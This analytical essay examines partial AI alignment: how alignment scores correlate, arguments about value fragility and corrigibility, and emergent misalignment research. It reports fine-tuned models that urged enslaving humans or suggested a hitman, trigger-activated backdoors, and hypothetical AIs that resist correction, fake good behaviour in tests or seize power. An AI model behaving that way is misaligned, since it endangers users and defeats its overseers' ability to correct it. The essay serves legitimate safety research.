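The best evidence for an overall alignment score comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as flattering users, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others, and 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive. A single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Self-preservation was the main exception, with almost no relation to that factor. If this pattern holds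 generally, an overall score helps predict even behaviors that nobody has tested.

Other studies found much less agreement. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between alignment tests across OpenAI's models, and the largest factor accounted for 28% of the variation. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

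The difference may come partly from the choice of models and tests. Petrova and Burden compared models from nine companies, ranging from very good to rather poor, and used the same AI judge throughout. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared models from one company on tests with many different formats. An overall score probably distinguishes good models from bad ones better than it ranks similar models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) supports this, since the safest and least safe of its 13 models mostly kept their ranks across benchmarks while the ranks of those in the middle changed.

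Petrova and Burden also found that their general factor correlated at 0.72 with a measure of capability, so an overall score may partly reflect how capable a model is. They acknowledge that the behaviors might go together only because developers train for all of them at once. A model with a high average can still be weak in one area. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 4.66 out of 5, but scored only 4.03 for resisting manipulation.

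Averaging safety scores can cancel out information. *SSP-Bench* (2026) combined nine different safety tests into one score, and the resulting ranking barely correlated with that of another safety benchmark. The two rankings agreed well when the average included only tests of whether models refuse hostile requests, because the other tests had shifted the average in the opposite direction.

Two models in Wang and colleagues' table have almost the same average score, about 0.6, but opposite strengths. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.89 for not completing harmful tasks and 0.32 for resisting planted instructions, while GPT-4o-mini scores 0.31 and 0.89. A company whose agent takes orders from trusted staff but reads emails from strangers should prefer GPT-4o-mini. Llama's strength matters more for a public chatbot that reads only its users' messages, although Llama may have scored well partly because it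 wasn't capable enough to finish the harmful tasks.

So an overall score makes most sense for a particular use. Anyone who chooses between two models is already weighing their faults, and a score at least makes the weights explicit. If the company knows which questions its customers will ask, it can weight each kind of failure by how often it will happen and how much harm it will do. At the pharmacy, dose questions would count for 60% of the score instead of 5%, and the blind-spot system would rightly score badly. The fair-weather system is harder to score this way, because the company has to know that rambling questions trigger its failures.

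## Whether nearly right values give nearly right outcomes

A pharmacy that scores its chatbots by the harm they do assumes that some faults do less harm than others. This is plainly true of chatbots, because misspelling a customer's name does less damage than recommending ten times the right dose. But some people think that something close to the equal-harm premise, that all faults do equal harm, is true of AI systems far more capable than any human. Such a system could reshape the world to suit its own values, so we might lose almost everything even if its values differed only slightly from ours.

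### The mind that never gets bored

The best-known example is in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out the single best experience and then replays it forever.

The essay has two more cases like this. One mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone. Another makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last mind is possible.)

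Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several parts of human value would make the future worthless. But he adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value", so even on his view some omissions are worse than others.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People value several things, and for some of these, no amount of the others can make up for the loss.
2. An AI system could lack one of these values and still be extremely capable.
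3. A capable enough system will bring about the outcome it ranks highest.
4. That outcome will contain little or none of whatever the system doesn't value.
5. Nobody will be able to correct the system, and it won't want to correct itself.

One objection to the second premise is that boredom is useful, so any intelligent mind would have it. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* answers that exploring is useful only up to a point. Suppose a gambler faces ten slot machines with unknown payouts. It makes sense to try them all for a while and then play the best one forever. But people want some novelty for its own sake, even when it no longer helps them find anything better.

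Even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would see nothing wrong with repeating one experience forever if it didn't value variety. It would judge the repetition by its own values, just as someone who doesn't care about stamps doesn't regard a life without stamps as a mistake.

The fourth premise rests on a general idea called extremal Goodhart, which Carlsmith sets out in an essay from late 2025. Two ways of scoring outcomes can agree closely on ordinary cases but disagree about extreme ones. In a class of schoolchildren, for example, longer essays may tend to be better, but the longest possible essay would be dreadful. Likewise, a system that searches a vast number of possible futures for the one that scores highest by slightly wrong values may find one that people don't value at all.

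Carlsmith points out that this reasoning would apply to people too. If Mara and Theo have slightly different values, a future optimized very hard for Theo's values might be nearly worthless to Mara. That may be a reason to doubt the reasoning, or to worry about giving anyone that much power. The problem is probably bigger for AI, since AI systems differ from people more than people differ from each other.

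The first premise seems the weakest to me. A wonderful day is surely worth something the first time someone lives it, and it isn't obvious that repeating it takes that worth away. Many people would prefer an endlessly repeated good day to extinction. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on something like novelty multiplying the value of everything else, so that a world without novelty is worth nothing. If novelty adds to that value instead, such a world loses only the part that novelty contributed. The three cases support multiplication only by appealing to our intuitions.

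### What the Institute now argues

The Institute no longer relies on such near misses. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls the novelty case implausible because engineers who could give a superintelligence every good value except one could almost surely also stop it from acting before they had finished. Carlsmith quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky similarly says that current technology is too poor to produce such a near miss.

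The Institute expects a bigger miss that is hard to foresee. Suppose an AI develops something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, and seems pleasingly humane to observers. Once powerful, it might satisfy its curiosity without being conscious, and preserve a version of humanity that it has edited to its taste. Even keen conservationists might edit nature if they could, by eliminating mosquitoes that kill children. The Institute argues that flourishing people aren't the most efficient solution to most problems, so a system will keep them around only if it cares about exactly that.

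The Institute also doubts that developers can fix this by trial and error. In its answer on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, it accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but argues that an AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many important ways from the first one powerful enough that a mistake is final. It says this worry applies whether progress is fast or slow.

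The Institute doesn't think alignment has to be perfect, though. It thinks skilled designers could in principle build an AI that tolerates some errors. They might also avoid having to list every human value, including novelty, by having the AI aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. But the Institute considers this a "pipe dream" with today's methods, in which developers grow an AI through training and don't understand what is inside it.

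So the Institute doesn't accept the equal-harm premise as it stands. It thinks the consequences of misalignment get abruptly worse below a threshold close to full alignment, and that developers in a hurry will almost certainly fall below that threshold.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving something out of an objective can be as costly as Yudkowsky feared, under certain assumptions. They imagine a person who builds a powerful robot to improve the world but can't list everything that matters. Their model has four parts:

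- The world has *L* attributes that the person cares about, such as a website's revenue or the well-being of its users. The person's utility *U*, which measures how good things are for them, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited, so the robot eventually can't raise one attribute without lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor, below which it can't go.
- The robot pursues a proxy, a stand-in objective that mentions only some of the attributes. It keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable score.

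The first result is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. That would improve its score, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

This may be harmless if the floor isn't very low, but the main theorem gives the condition under which it leads to disaster. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimizing the proxy will push utility below *u* if the floor of a missing attribute is low enough, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every *u*, the set of achievable states with utility of at least *u* is *compact*. Roughly, that means pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*.

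Diminishing returns are the most natural way to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the benefit of each additional unit of an attribute, relative to the resources that unit uses, keeps shrinking toward zero as the attribute increases. They also assume that each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and that the resources needed for one more unit never fall below some minimum.

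### Food and water for a town

Suppose a town has a budget of 10, in millions of dollars, and an AI system decides how to split it between food and water. Let *x* be the spending on food and *y* the spending on water. The true value of a split is

ln *x* + ln *y*

where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula gives both goods diminishing returns. It also means that no amount of food can make up for having no water. The best split is 5 and 5, which has a value of 3.22.

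Now suppose the system gives water the wrong weight, *w*, so that it maximizes ln *x* + *w* ln *y* instead. It will spend 10/(1 + *w*) on food and the rest on water. The last column of this table shows how big a budget a perfectly aligned system would need to do equally well:

| Weight on water | Food | Water | True value | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
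| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 3.22 | 9.99 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 | 9.43 |
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 | 5.75 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Falls without limit | 0 |

A system that underweights water by 10% wastes only about 0.1% of the budget, because near the best split a dollar does almost as much good spent on food as on water. A system that gives water a tenth of its proper weight wastes more than 40% of the budget. Each further tenfold cut in that weight lowers the true value by about 2.3, without limit.

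So the equal-harm premise is false even in this example, which shows how bad it can be to leave something out. How much harm results depends a lot on the size of the error, and the terrible outcomes come from giving water no weight or almost none.

The example fits the theorem if we measure each good by its logarithm, which has no lower limit. But the result changes if the goods can replace one another. Suppose the system is buying rice and potatoes, and only the total amount of food matters, so the true value is *x* + *y*. A system that ignores potatoes will spend all 10 on rice, which is as good as any other split.

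There are also cases in between, where ignoring one of the goods is a serious mistake but not a catastrophe. If the true value is √*x* + √*y*, the best split is worth 4.47, while spending everything on *x* is worth 3.16. A perfectly aligned system could achieve 3.16 with half the budget.

The theorem doesn't imply disaster in either of these cases. Rice can replace potatoes indefinitely without making anyone worse off, and in the square-root case the floor of zero isn't low enough for the theorem to apply. The novelty argument likewise depends on whether other things can replace novelty. A future without novelty is worthless if novelty is like water, but we'd hardly miss it if it's like potatoes.

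### Stopping in time

The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes a fixed proxy as far as possible. Suppose the town starts with 2 for food and 8 for water, and the robot's proxy counts only food. The robot moves 1 at a time from water to food. The true value rises from 2.77 to 3.22 over the first three steps, because the town needed more food. It falls back to 2.77 after three more steps, and it keeps falling after that. A robot that ignores water can therefore still do good if someone stops it in time.

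Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern in a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these four goals the designers put in the proxy, the users and designers eventually end up worse off overall than when they started. When the proxy is revenue and engagement, the overall outcome improves at first, then levels off and declines.

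They offer two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every attribute that its objective doesn't mention exactly as it was, so that any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. This is hard to do, because the person presumably doesn't have a complete list of those attributes.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. If the robot works only on whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources needed to improve it, its first steps are sure to help. People then have to update the objective before the robot goes too far. In the town, they would tell it to work on food at first and stop it at 5. This guarantee requires that the robot doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. A robot that wasted resources might destroy a great deal of water to get a tiny bit more food, and the only safe choice would be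 to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two remedies can even lead to the best possible outcome, although the proxy is incomplete at every step. But this protection fails if the robot prevents people from changing its objective or switching it off.

### Following instructions safely

Carlsmith's essay, a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that value is fragile in one kind of system. An AI that pursues long-term outcomes and optimizes extremely hard for values that aren't exactly right will produce a result that is roughly worthless to people. But Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, without resisting shutdown or trying to take control.

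Yudkowsky calls the first kind of system a "sovereign", an AI with values so good that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would probably take over the world, because that would help it achieve its goals. So perfect values aren't enough to keep people in charge, and Carlsmith thinks they may not be necessary either.

The important difference is whether the system's values apply to outcomes or to actions. An honest person, for example, rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons. They aren't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, so they won't lie today even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies next week.

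Filters can work quite well even when they contain errors. Suppose the town's system maximizes only food but follows an instruction to spend at least 4 on water. It will spend 6 on food and 4 on water, which has a value of 3.18. If it mistakenly uses a minimum of 3.5, the value is still 3.12. Without the instruction, the system would leave the town with no water.

Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. An image classifier's concept of a cat is a bit strange, and someone can fool it with changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person, but it can still sort ordinary photos well. Its concept would probably have to be much closer to ours if we used it to create the most catlike image possible, because that search would favor images where the two concepts differ.

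An AI might have learned a concept that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI will be dishonest in some cases, but it doesn't follow that it will be dishonest when it matters, let alone that it will try to take over. Two people may disagree about whether some strange hypothetical counts as lying, and we can still trust them both.

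Carlsmith says that people have argued for the fragility of value, but that nobody has made a similar case for the "fragility of corrigibility", where corrigibility roughly means accepting correction. Anyone making that case would have to show that a slight difference in how an AI makes decisions, invisible in training, would probably lead it to seek power in catastrophic ways. They would also have to explain why today's models behave fairly well in many situations that their training didn't cover.

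Carlsmith discusses several good objections to this. One is that a system may find a way around the filter that is nearly as bad as what the filter rules out, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The town's system could give 4 to the water department, as instructed, and then have the department spend it on food. If we forbid that too, a system with very many options is likely to find another that the rules don't cover, even if it understands the rules perfectly.

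Another problem is how much weight the filter should have. If it's too weak, a big enough gain will outweigh it, as the hotel's commission outweighed Mara's safety. If it's absolute, the system may become too cautious to be useful.

The Institute also expects superintelligent systems to constantly face situations unlike those in their training, because they'll have many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could raise a system's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, and then test it thoroughly at that level before relying on it. But the tests won't help much if the system behaves well in them to mislead the developers.

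I think Carlsmith is right that an AI with imperfect values won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. This argument works best for systems that have few ways around their instructions. It's much less reassuring about superintelligence, and Carlsmith agrees. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to turn down opportunities to seize power.

### Systems that help to correct themselves

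Small errors in an AI's values would matter less if the AI helped people find and fix them. The traditional worry is that it would resist correction. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains why people thought corrigibility was desirable but unnatural. Developers want to be able to change an AI's preferences in case they got them wrong, but a rational agent will normally want to keep its preferences, because if they were changed it would stop working toward what it currently wants.

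Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that this needn't apply to an AI that acts on what its overseer wants now. If the overseer wants to correct the AI, accepting correction is part of doing what the overseer wants. The AI can work this out without knowing the overseer's preferences in much detail, as long as it realizes that people who press an off switch want the machine to turn off and that people don't like being misled.

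Christiano then claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible and better aligned over time. Even an AI that understands its overseer imperfectly can tell that the overseer would like it to understand better. So it will help to improve itself and will build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano describes this as a broad "basin of attraction", in which deviations tend to be corrected, so developers don't have to keep the AI exactly on target.

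As a simple model with invented numbers, suppose each round of correction halves a system's error and each upgrade then adds 1. A system that starts with an error of 8 goes to 5, then to 3.5, and eventually settles near 2. A system that starts at 4 also settles near 2, so in this model it hardly matters in the long run which of the two the developers started with.

Now suppose a system with an error above 10 refuses correction. A system that starts at 9 will still settle near 2, but one that starts at 11 will go to 12, then 13, and keep getting worse. If Christiano is right, small errors do little harm inside the basin, but at its edge a slightly larger error leads to a much worse outcome.

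It also matters why the system accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals and thinks correction serves them, a slight difference in goals could turn it into an adversary. Christiano acknowledges this, and also that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin. An AI's learned corrigibility could also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that people can correct only the errors they can find. If you build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake, you'll soon find and fix the leaks. But you won't learn what an ocean storm will do to the ship after ten years of rust. To prepare for that, you need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

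Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory. They can train a model to avoid a bad behavior they have noticed, but they can't tell whether they've removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Once they have fixed every visible problem, the tests can't guide further correction. In the simple model, correction would halve only the visible part of the error, and any hidden part would remain.

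A willing AI may not be able to help much with this. Gillen's examples are based on human psychology. A person may have a desire they don't know about until they have the chance to satisfy it, or a habit they'll give up as soon as they examine it. They can't warn anybody beforehand and may not want to afterward.

Readers of the post asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI has started to notice a problem in itself but still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expects most of these changes to be quick. One reader replied that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, and Gillen conceded that it's sometimes possible to catch such a process partway.

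Gillen concludes that this route to a corrigible AI is almost certain to fail. Gillen bases this on imagining many flaws that tests would miss and roughly estimating how likely they are, and admits that such estimates can be biased in either direction. The ship argument is more convincing. It shows that willingness to be corrected isn't enough without a way to find the errors, but it doesn't establish how many hidden flaws there will be or whether they would make an AI stop cooperating.

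### An AI that cares a little

Some people hope that if everything else fails and an AI with the wrong values takes control, it would still care about humans slightly, and that this would be enough because the AI would be so rich.

The town example shows why this is a reasonable hope. A system that gives water a thousandth of its proper weight does terribly when the budget is 10. But if the budget grows a million times larger, the same system will spend about 9,990 on water, far more than the 5 a perfect system would have spent from the original budget. A system that gives water no weight at all will spend nothing on it, however large the budget.

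The way people treat animals is some evidence for the hope that an AI with nearly right values would still be a little kind to humans. People spend money on animal sanctuaries and nature reserves, even though the animals can do nothing for them in return. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being kind, so it wouldn't be very surprising if the systems kept a little kindness.

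One reply is that a superintelligence would not necessarily spare the Earth just because doing so would take very little of its resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with machinery to collect its light. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would lose about 0.000000045% of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18, a request he says Arnault would refuse.

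This argument is a good answer to the claim that an AI would spare us just because doing so would take few resources. But it doesn't show that an AI that cares about us a little would refuse to spare us. Arnault turns down strangers partly because there are so many of them, and he might well pay $77 to save the life of someone he cared about even slightly.

The AI might also have reasons to get rid of us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. Soares adds that humans haven't killed all the cows, but the horse population fell sharply after the invention of the car. A slight concern for humans would protect us only if it outweighed whatever the AI stood to gain by removing us.

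The Institute's main reply is that the AI would have to care about us in the right way. Suppose it cares slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. The Institute doesn't predict any of these outcomes specifically. It also expects the AI's other preferences to interfere, so that the AI would want to change the people it preserved.

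Some of these examples seem less likely if the AI pays attention to how people react. An AI that cares even a little about what people want should notice if they hate what it's doing for them. But the Institute is right that more resources don't help if the target is wrong. If the town's system has a slight fondness for blue liquids instead of water, it will spend a larger budget on more blue liquid.

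People also disagree about what counts as success. If the AI left humans a millionth of the universe's resources, they might live extremely well by today's standards, and this would be far better than extinction. The Institute would still regard it as a tragedy, because humanity could have had the rest.

### Which systems can afford a small shortfall

In most AI systems that people use now, a small shortfall in alignment does little harm because the systems have limited power and people can usually retrain or replace them. A chatbot that is slightly too eager to flatter its users will do some harm, but less than a more eager one would. However, a small error can still do great harm if it affects something irreplaceable, such as a patient's life.

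The kind of shortfall in a system's values matters most when the system can't be stopped and has the power to remake the world. The loss may be tiny if its values include everything people value with slightly wrong weights, but nearly total if they leave out something essential, even if everything else is right. Developers would find it hard to tell these two cases apart in advance, because a system that ignores water, for example, will look fine as long as someone else is responsible for the water supply.

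Systems that accept correction fall between these extremes. Even quite large errors can be tolerable if people notice them in time to fix them. In the town, someone who checks the water supply after every step can stop the food-loving system at the best possible moment, but if they check only every tenth step, the water will be gone by the time they look.

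## Whether good and bad traits come together

People can't check everything an AI system does, so if a system running a town neglects the water supply, they'd like to know whether it is likely to neglect the hospitals too. The unity premise, which comes from the Stoic view that whoever has one virtue has them all, implies that a system lacking one good trait lacks the others.

The strong form of the premise is that any system with one good trait has all the others. The weak form is only that traits tend to go together. Suppose that out of 100 AI systems, 20 lie to their users and 20 flatter them. If the two faults were unrelated, we'd expect about four systems to have both. If 12 have both, then 60% of the systems that lie also flatter, compared with 10% of those that don't lie, which supports the weak form. The strong form requires the same 20 systems to do both, so a single liar that doesn't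 flatter refutes it.

If the strong form is supposed to predict what systems will do, the eight systems that lie but don't flatter are evidence against it. A Stoic could reply that these systems aren't really frank, because enough pressure would make them flatter too. That may be true, but it's a claim about how much pressure their good conduct would withstand.

Petrova and Burden found that good traits went together across 24 finished models, but possibly just because developers train for all of those traits at once. A better test is to change one trait deliberately and see whether the others change with it.

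### Teaching a model one bad habit

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper that extends work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code that contains a security hole without mentioning it.

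As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow bad task.

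The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Even at these rates, many answers are ordinary. If every answer from the trained GPT-4o had the same 20% chance of being misaligned, someone who asked it five of these questions would have about a one in three chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three kinds of control:

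- models that they trained in much the same way on secure code
- models that they trained on the same insecure code, but with a user who asks for it openly, for instance to teach a class about security
- "jailbroken" models, which they trained to stop refusing harmful requests

None of the controls showed similar misconduct in the original tests. The second is the most interesting, because the code is the same and only the reason for writing it differs. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not just their content. This resembles the Stoic view that a sage and a fool could perform the same act and only the sage would be acting well.

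The jailbroken models are evidence against the strong form of the premise, because they and the insecure-code models each kept a good trait that the other lost. The jailbroken models went along with harmful requests but didn't volunteer harm across a broad range of topics. The insecure-code models did volunteer harm, but they usually still refused openly harmful requests.

The training examples don't have to look harmful. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model that had been instructed to be "evil and misaligned". They left those instructions out of the training data, but the lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers too, most often when a question had the same format as the lists.

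### How closely the bad traits moved together

We can't tell from a single rate of misaligned answers which traits have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight traits separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They trained eight models on each of 13 narrow bad datasets, for a total of 104 trained models, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training.

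The traits mostly got worse together. One shared factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation in how much the models changed, and all eight traits contributed to it in the same direction. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible change, the average shift was 0.23. For control models trained on good answers, the average was −0.02, a slight improvement.

The 77.5% figure probably overstates how closely the traits are linked. Domingues and colleagues removed the average differences between datasets before calculating it, but not those between models, which were large. Ministral-3-14B got much worse at nearly everything, with an average shift of 0.57, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the training method reached only part of its unusual design. Including one model that changes a lot and another that hardly changes will make any set of traits look closely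 related.

The general trend had many exceptions, and deception and help with weapons followed it least closely. Two models can also have identical scores on the eight questions from the original experiments but quite different faults. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores, and in 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one trait. Training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but it still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

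### Bad conduct that needs a trigger

Betley and colleagues also found that training could produce a model that misbehaves only when a user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. They planted that trigger on purpose, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that ordinary features of the training data can become triggers without anyone intending it.

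In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the set, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its answers were also fine when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Asking how to make quick money "in the maritime industry" produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, while the ordinary version of that question produced none.

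Mixing insecure code with normal, helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions but told the model to write its answers inside a small code template, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

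They also re-examined the control in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples had seemed aligned, but they gave a significant number of misaligned answers when the questions included cues from the training prompts. Intent may still matter, but this control is weaker evidence of that than it first seemed.

These results partly fit the unity premise. In the setting that brings out the bad conduct, one fault brings others. For example, a model that learned to poison fish dishes also gave bad advice to bored anglers. But the same model behaves well everywhere else, so any unity here is in how it behaves in one kind of situation, not in the model as a whole.

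### Teaching a model one good habit

If one bad habit can spread, perhaps a good one can too. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model with seven billion weights, and trained it to be helpful, with no safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test that covers topics such as weapons, hacking and harassment.

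They then gave the model 1,000 more examples, half of them about being helpful and half about safety. To make the safety examples, they had a larger model criticize harmful answers and rewrite them according to a written constitution. They used four constitutions:

- The *virtuous* one draws on Aristotle and tells the AI to exercise good judgment.
- The *deontological* one sets out duties that hold whatever the consequences.
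- The *consequentialist* one judges everything by its results.
- The *subordinate* one, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, tells the AI to serve human goals and not choose its own.

For each constitution, they trained one model on safety examples of every kind, one on examples about harassment only, and one on examples about illegal acts only. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful answers across the whole test:

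| Constitution | All kinds of safety example | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the worst of these results, 35.8%, is far better than 92.1%. The models also improved on topics that Del Pinal and colleagues had completely filtered out of their training. After training on examples about harassment only, harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers fell from 97.6% to between 32% and 44%, depending on the constitution. After training on examples about illegal acts only, harmful answers involving misinformation fell from 90.7% to between 13% and 29%.

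Which constitution produced the safest model depended on how broad the training was. The virtuous model was the safest after training on every kind of example, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. So a model's good behavior on familiar problems isn't enough to predict how well that behavior will carry over to new ones.

It isn't clear that several good traits improved here. All the requests in HarmBench are harmful, so a model can pass by refusing every one. A model that learns to refuse requests about harassment and then also refuses requests about weapons may be applying one trait to two topics. Finding that a model trained to be kind also became honest would be stronger evidence that good traits come together.

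Del Pinal and colleagues have some evidence that the models learned more than a habit of refusing. They asked the models whether they would endorse various moral statements, none of which resembled the training examples. Among the models trained only on harassment, the deontological one answered like someone who believes in strict duties 96% of the time, and the consequentialist one did so 32% of the time. On statements about judging acts by their results, the deontological model gave the consequentialist answer 35% of the time and the consequentialist model 84%. The models may partly have been repeating vocabulary from their training examples, which came from a model that was following the constitution. The subordinate models fitted their expected outlook less clearly, partly because the one with broad training hedged so much.

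Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI, in which a small share of good examples improved most alignment scores, points the same way.

### Why one trait might bring others

Researchers have proposed several explanations of emergent misalignment, and they have different implications for partly aligned systems.

According to the *persona selection model*, which Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who quietly hands over insecure code is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so training on such code makes malicious characters more likely to appear. Their other bad traits appear too, just as a villain in a novel who cheats at cards will probably also lie. Betley and colleagues cite evidence of a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern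 of activity inside the network that training on insecure code strengthens and that then appears when the model answers unrelated questions.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation for why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that being bad in general is a more stable solution for training than being bad at one task, and that it fits the training data better. If so, a model has to learn more to become bad at one task than to become bad in general.

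On this explanation, a partly aligned system is a mixture of characters, and its degree of alignment is how often the good one appears. Its faults should be related, so someone who finds one can guess at the others. But they need to know which character produced the fault, because a lazy programmer and a saboteur may both write insecure code, while only the saboteur is likely to recommend a hitman.

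Su, Zhou and colleagues make a similar proposal in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). A latent variable is something we can't observe directly but can infer from its effects. They distinguish a model's character, a lasting disposition acquired in training, from the persona it shows in a particular conversation. They trained two models to answer ordinary questions about health, careers or cars in an evil, flattering or fact-inventing manner. Each trait learned on one subject also appeared in answers about the others. The evil models kept their general knowledge, so the change wasn't a loss of ability.

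Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 bad answers that followed a trigger and 500 good answers without one. The bad trait stayed close to its normal level until the trigger appeared, then rose sharply. A partly aligned system could therefore have a bad character that rarely shows, and its rate of bad answers would be a poor measure of how bad that character is. However, these experiments mainly show one trait spreading across subjects. They don't show that a model that flatters will also become malicious, and Su and colleagues don't claim that character explains everything.

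In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to play 100 different people and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after it was trained on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person.

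Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when they played openly toxic characters. This is a good argument that the selection of a villainous character isn't the whole explanation. The evidence on consistency is weaker, because the measure of consistency fell by an average of 60% even after training on secure code, compared with 75% after insecure code.

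If collapse is the main cause, a partly aligned system will be erratic. Its faults won't form a recognizable character, and finding one fault will give us more reason to expect others without helping us predict what they are. Asking the same question many times would be a good way to detect the problem, as it was for the erratic chatbot at the pharmacy.

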